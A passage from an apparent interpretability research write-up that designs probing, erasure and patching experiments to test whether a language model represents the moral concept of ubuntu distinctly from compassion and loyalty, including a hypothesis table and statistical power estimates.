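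The contrast uses four averages, so its noise has twice the variance of a simple difference in means with the same number of stories per group. Networks also respond non-additively to many combinations, so one should compute the same contrast for an unrelated pair, such as courage and good-will, for comparison. The test still needs stories like the one about the club member who sends money to strangers abroad, which a genuine ubuntu direction should not respond to.

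Next come the interventions. The researcher erases *u* at every layer from the one where a probe first detects it, confirms with validation probes that the erasure was complete and selective, and patches *u* between matched stories. The same steps follow for compassion and loyalty. Each of four hypotheses predicts a different set of results:

| Hypothesis | Probing | Erasure | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
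| Distinct and used | *u* identifies ubuntu in new settings | Removing *u* damages ubuntu verdicts but not compassion verdicts | Swapping *u* changes the ubuntu verdict |
| Distinct and unused | *u* identifies ubuntu in new settings | Removing *u* changes no verdicts | Swapping *u* changes no verdicts |
| Composed of related concepts | Compassion and loyalty together identify ubuntu, and *u* adds nothing | Removing either related concept damages ubuntu verdicts | Swapping in the missing part creates an ubuntu verdict |
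| Absent | No probe separates ubuntu from related concepts better than word counts do | Removing compassion changes verdicts on ubuntu stories, and removing *u* doesn't | Matched ubuntu stories get the same verdict, so there is nothing to transfer |

Each hypothesis has results that would refute it. "Distinct and used" is wrong if completely erasing *u* leaves the ubuntu verdicts unchanged and a nonlinear probe can't find the concept anywhere either. If a nonlinear probe does find it, the erasure missed part of the concept and the question stays open. "Distinct and unused" is wrong if swapping *u* and swapping the whole activation both change the verdicts on new stories in the predicted direction. "Composed" is wrong if erasing both compassion and loyalty leaves the ubuntu verdicts unchanged. "Absent" is wrong if a probe reliably separates ubuntu from each related concept in new settings,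 or if the model's verdicts stay correct on cases where ubuntu and those concepts diverge.

Even if the third hypothesis is true, the model could still understand Metz's account, because Metz himself builds ubuntu out of two simpler relations. The model would understand the account if it combined these relations properly, but not if it merely added them up. The stories about the club member can be used to test which it does.

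### Why compassion must be erased too

Suppose the researcher erases only the ubuntu direction, and the share of correct ubuntu verdicts falls from 85% to 60%. This fall may not mean that the model was using ubuntu. If the erased direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the compassion direction, the projection also removes 49% of the compassion direction's squared length, so a model that relied only on compassion might show the same fall.

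Repeating the erasure with compassion separates the two explanations. If the model uses a distinct concept of ubuntu, removing either concept should mainly damage verdicts about that concept. If it uses compassion for both, removing compassion should damage both sets of verdicts, probably more than removing ubuntu did. Loyalty needs the same test, because a model could separate ubuntu from compassion and still use one concept for ubuntu and loyalty.

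A model with a distinct concept of ubuntu may still work it out from compassion and loyalty in its early layers, so erasing compassion there would damage its ubuntu verdicts anyway. The researcher should therefore also run a test that erases compassion only from the layers after ubuntu becomes decodable. The verdicts should survive this if the concept is distinct, but would fail if the model is still combining compassion and loyalty.

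The test also needs enough stories to detect a modest effect. With 50 test cases, a fall from 85% to 75% is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 8 percentage points. With 200 cases, the standard error is about 4 points. Both figures treat the two runs as independent, which is cautious because the runs use the same stories. The real effect could be smaller than 10 points. Liga and colleagues set a few hundred neurons that separated moral pairs from other pairs to their average values, and this weakened moral verdicts by only 5–9% in the four models where the effect was specific to morality. Measuring changes in log-odds would help, because an erasure can weaken a verdict considerably without reversing it.
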